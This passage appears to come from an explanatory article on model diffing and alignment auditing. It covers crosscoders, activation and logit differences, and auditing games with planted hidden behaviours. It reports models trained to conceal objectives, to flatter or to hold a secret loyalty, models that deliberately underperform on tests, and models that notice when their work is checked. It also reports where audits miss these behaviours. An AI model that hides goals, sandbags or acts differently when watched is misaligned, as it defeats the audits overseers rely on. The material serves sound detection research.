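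Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in five out of five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. These runs retrained only the crosscoder, so they don't show whether Qwen would have the feature if Alibaba retrained it with a new seed. The researchers also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base model, which could explain the match. Anthropic adds that the method doesn't show whether a feature came from a deliberate decision or from the training data.

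### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint is easier, because much of the network stays the same. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across pretraining checkpoints. For fine-tuned models, Bricken and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024) start with a sparse autoencoder for the original model, then retrain it in stages, changing the data and the model separately. Barez and colleagues explain that this helps separate features that come from fine-tuning from those that only reflect the new text.

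Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for crosscoders because it may change the activations only slightly and on few inputs, so missing the change hardly increases the crosscoder's error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore add a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models with known changes, they found features that affected the new behaviour when steered. Their method did about as well as a simpler one that subtracts the activations directly.

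The simpler method comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right).$$

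Scaling up this difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on number sequences alone had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included cats.

They gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the broad objective for 91% of them after sending at most five prompts. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, the agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

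The traces seem to come from overfitting to training sets whose examples all share one theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models with narrow, planted changes, and would probably be much lower for a flaw that developed during broad training.

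Output scores can reveal more in these diluted cases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the score that each model gives to every possible next token,

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v(x)$ is the score for token $v$ after text $x$. They list the tokens whose scores rise most at each position, then count which tokens recur. This worked better than activation differences even when two thirds of the training text was unrelated.

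They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about which answers tend to score well with reward models, the models that grade answers during training. Further training had taught the Llama model to hide these beliefs, but a single pass still found tokens related to at least a third of them. One was "chocolate", which related to the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

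Comparing only the text that models write can miss differences between them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two such methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. Both methods failed to detect this assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers to the researchers' prompts. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it.

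### Audits with a planted answer

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Researchers can then measure how often the search succeeds, which they can't do when nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game by Taylor and colleagues, also from 2025. The auditing team had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and it classified only one model correctly. Three of the five were normal, so classifying them all as normal would have scored better.

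Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They built 56 models from the same Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained each model not to disclose it. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Tools | Average success |
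|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals sometimes helped, but they did worse than the best prompting tools. For one of the models that were easiest to audit, the agent found the model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with prompting tools. In other cases, the agent had useful evidence from inside the model but failed to draw the right conclusion.

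Success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the tools they used. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing its behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

None of the tools in this benchmark compared a model with the original Llama. The results therefore show how hard an audit is without a comparison model, but not how well model diffing would have done.

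### When both models have the flaw

Comparing two models can miss a flaw they share. A crosscoder would list the flaw as a shared feature, and if both models represent it identically, subtracting their activations would remove it. For example, a comparison of Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model might miss the Communist Party feature that both have.

Comparing efficient solvers with one another works worst for finding flaws that the training task forces on all of them. For example, if training rewards models for noticing when someone is checking their work, the comparison won't show that anything is wrong.

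To find a flaw by comparing models, researchers need a second model that lacks the flaw, and independent evidence that it does. Anthropic suggests comparing a new model with a trusted earlier version. A closely related model will have few differences to examine, but it may already have the flaw. A checkpoint from the very start of training has no learned flaws, but the differences include everything the model has learned since.

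Using several comparison models helps only if their flaws are fairly independent. If each of five models had a 50% chance of sharing the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all five shared it would be about 3%. If the flaw came from text that all five had trained on, that chance could be close to 100%. Experiments with planted behaviours avoid this problem because the researchers know the original model didn't have the behaviour they added.

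Even a suitable comparison can miss a change in how a model uses features it already had. Minder and colleagues note that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

Researchers can also predict which mechanism the task alone would produce, without comparing models. If the task is to count 1s in threes, for example, a machine that counts in sixes stands out. Researchers can make similar predictions about small parts of a language model, such as that word statistics will lead it to represent the months in a circle. But they have no comparable theory of which goals a model would acquire from training.
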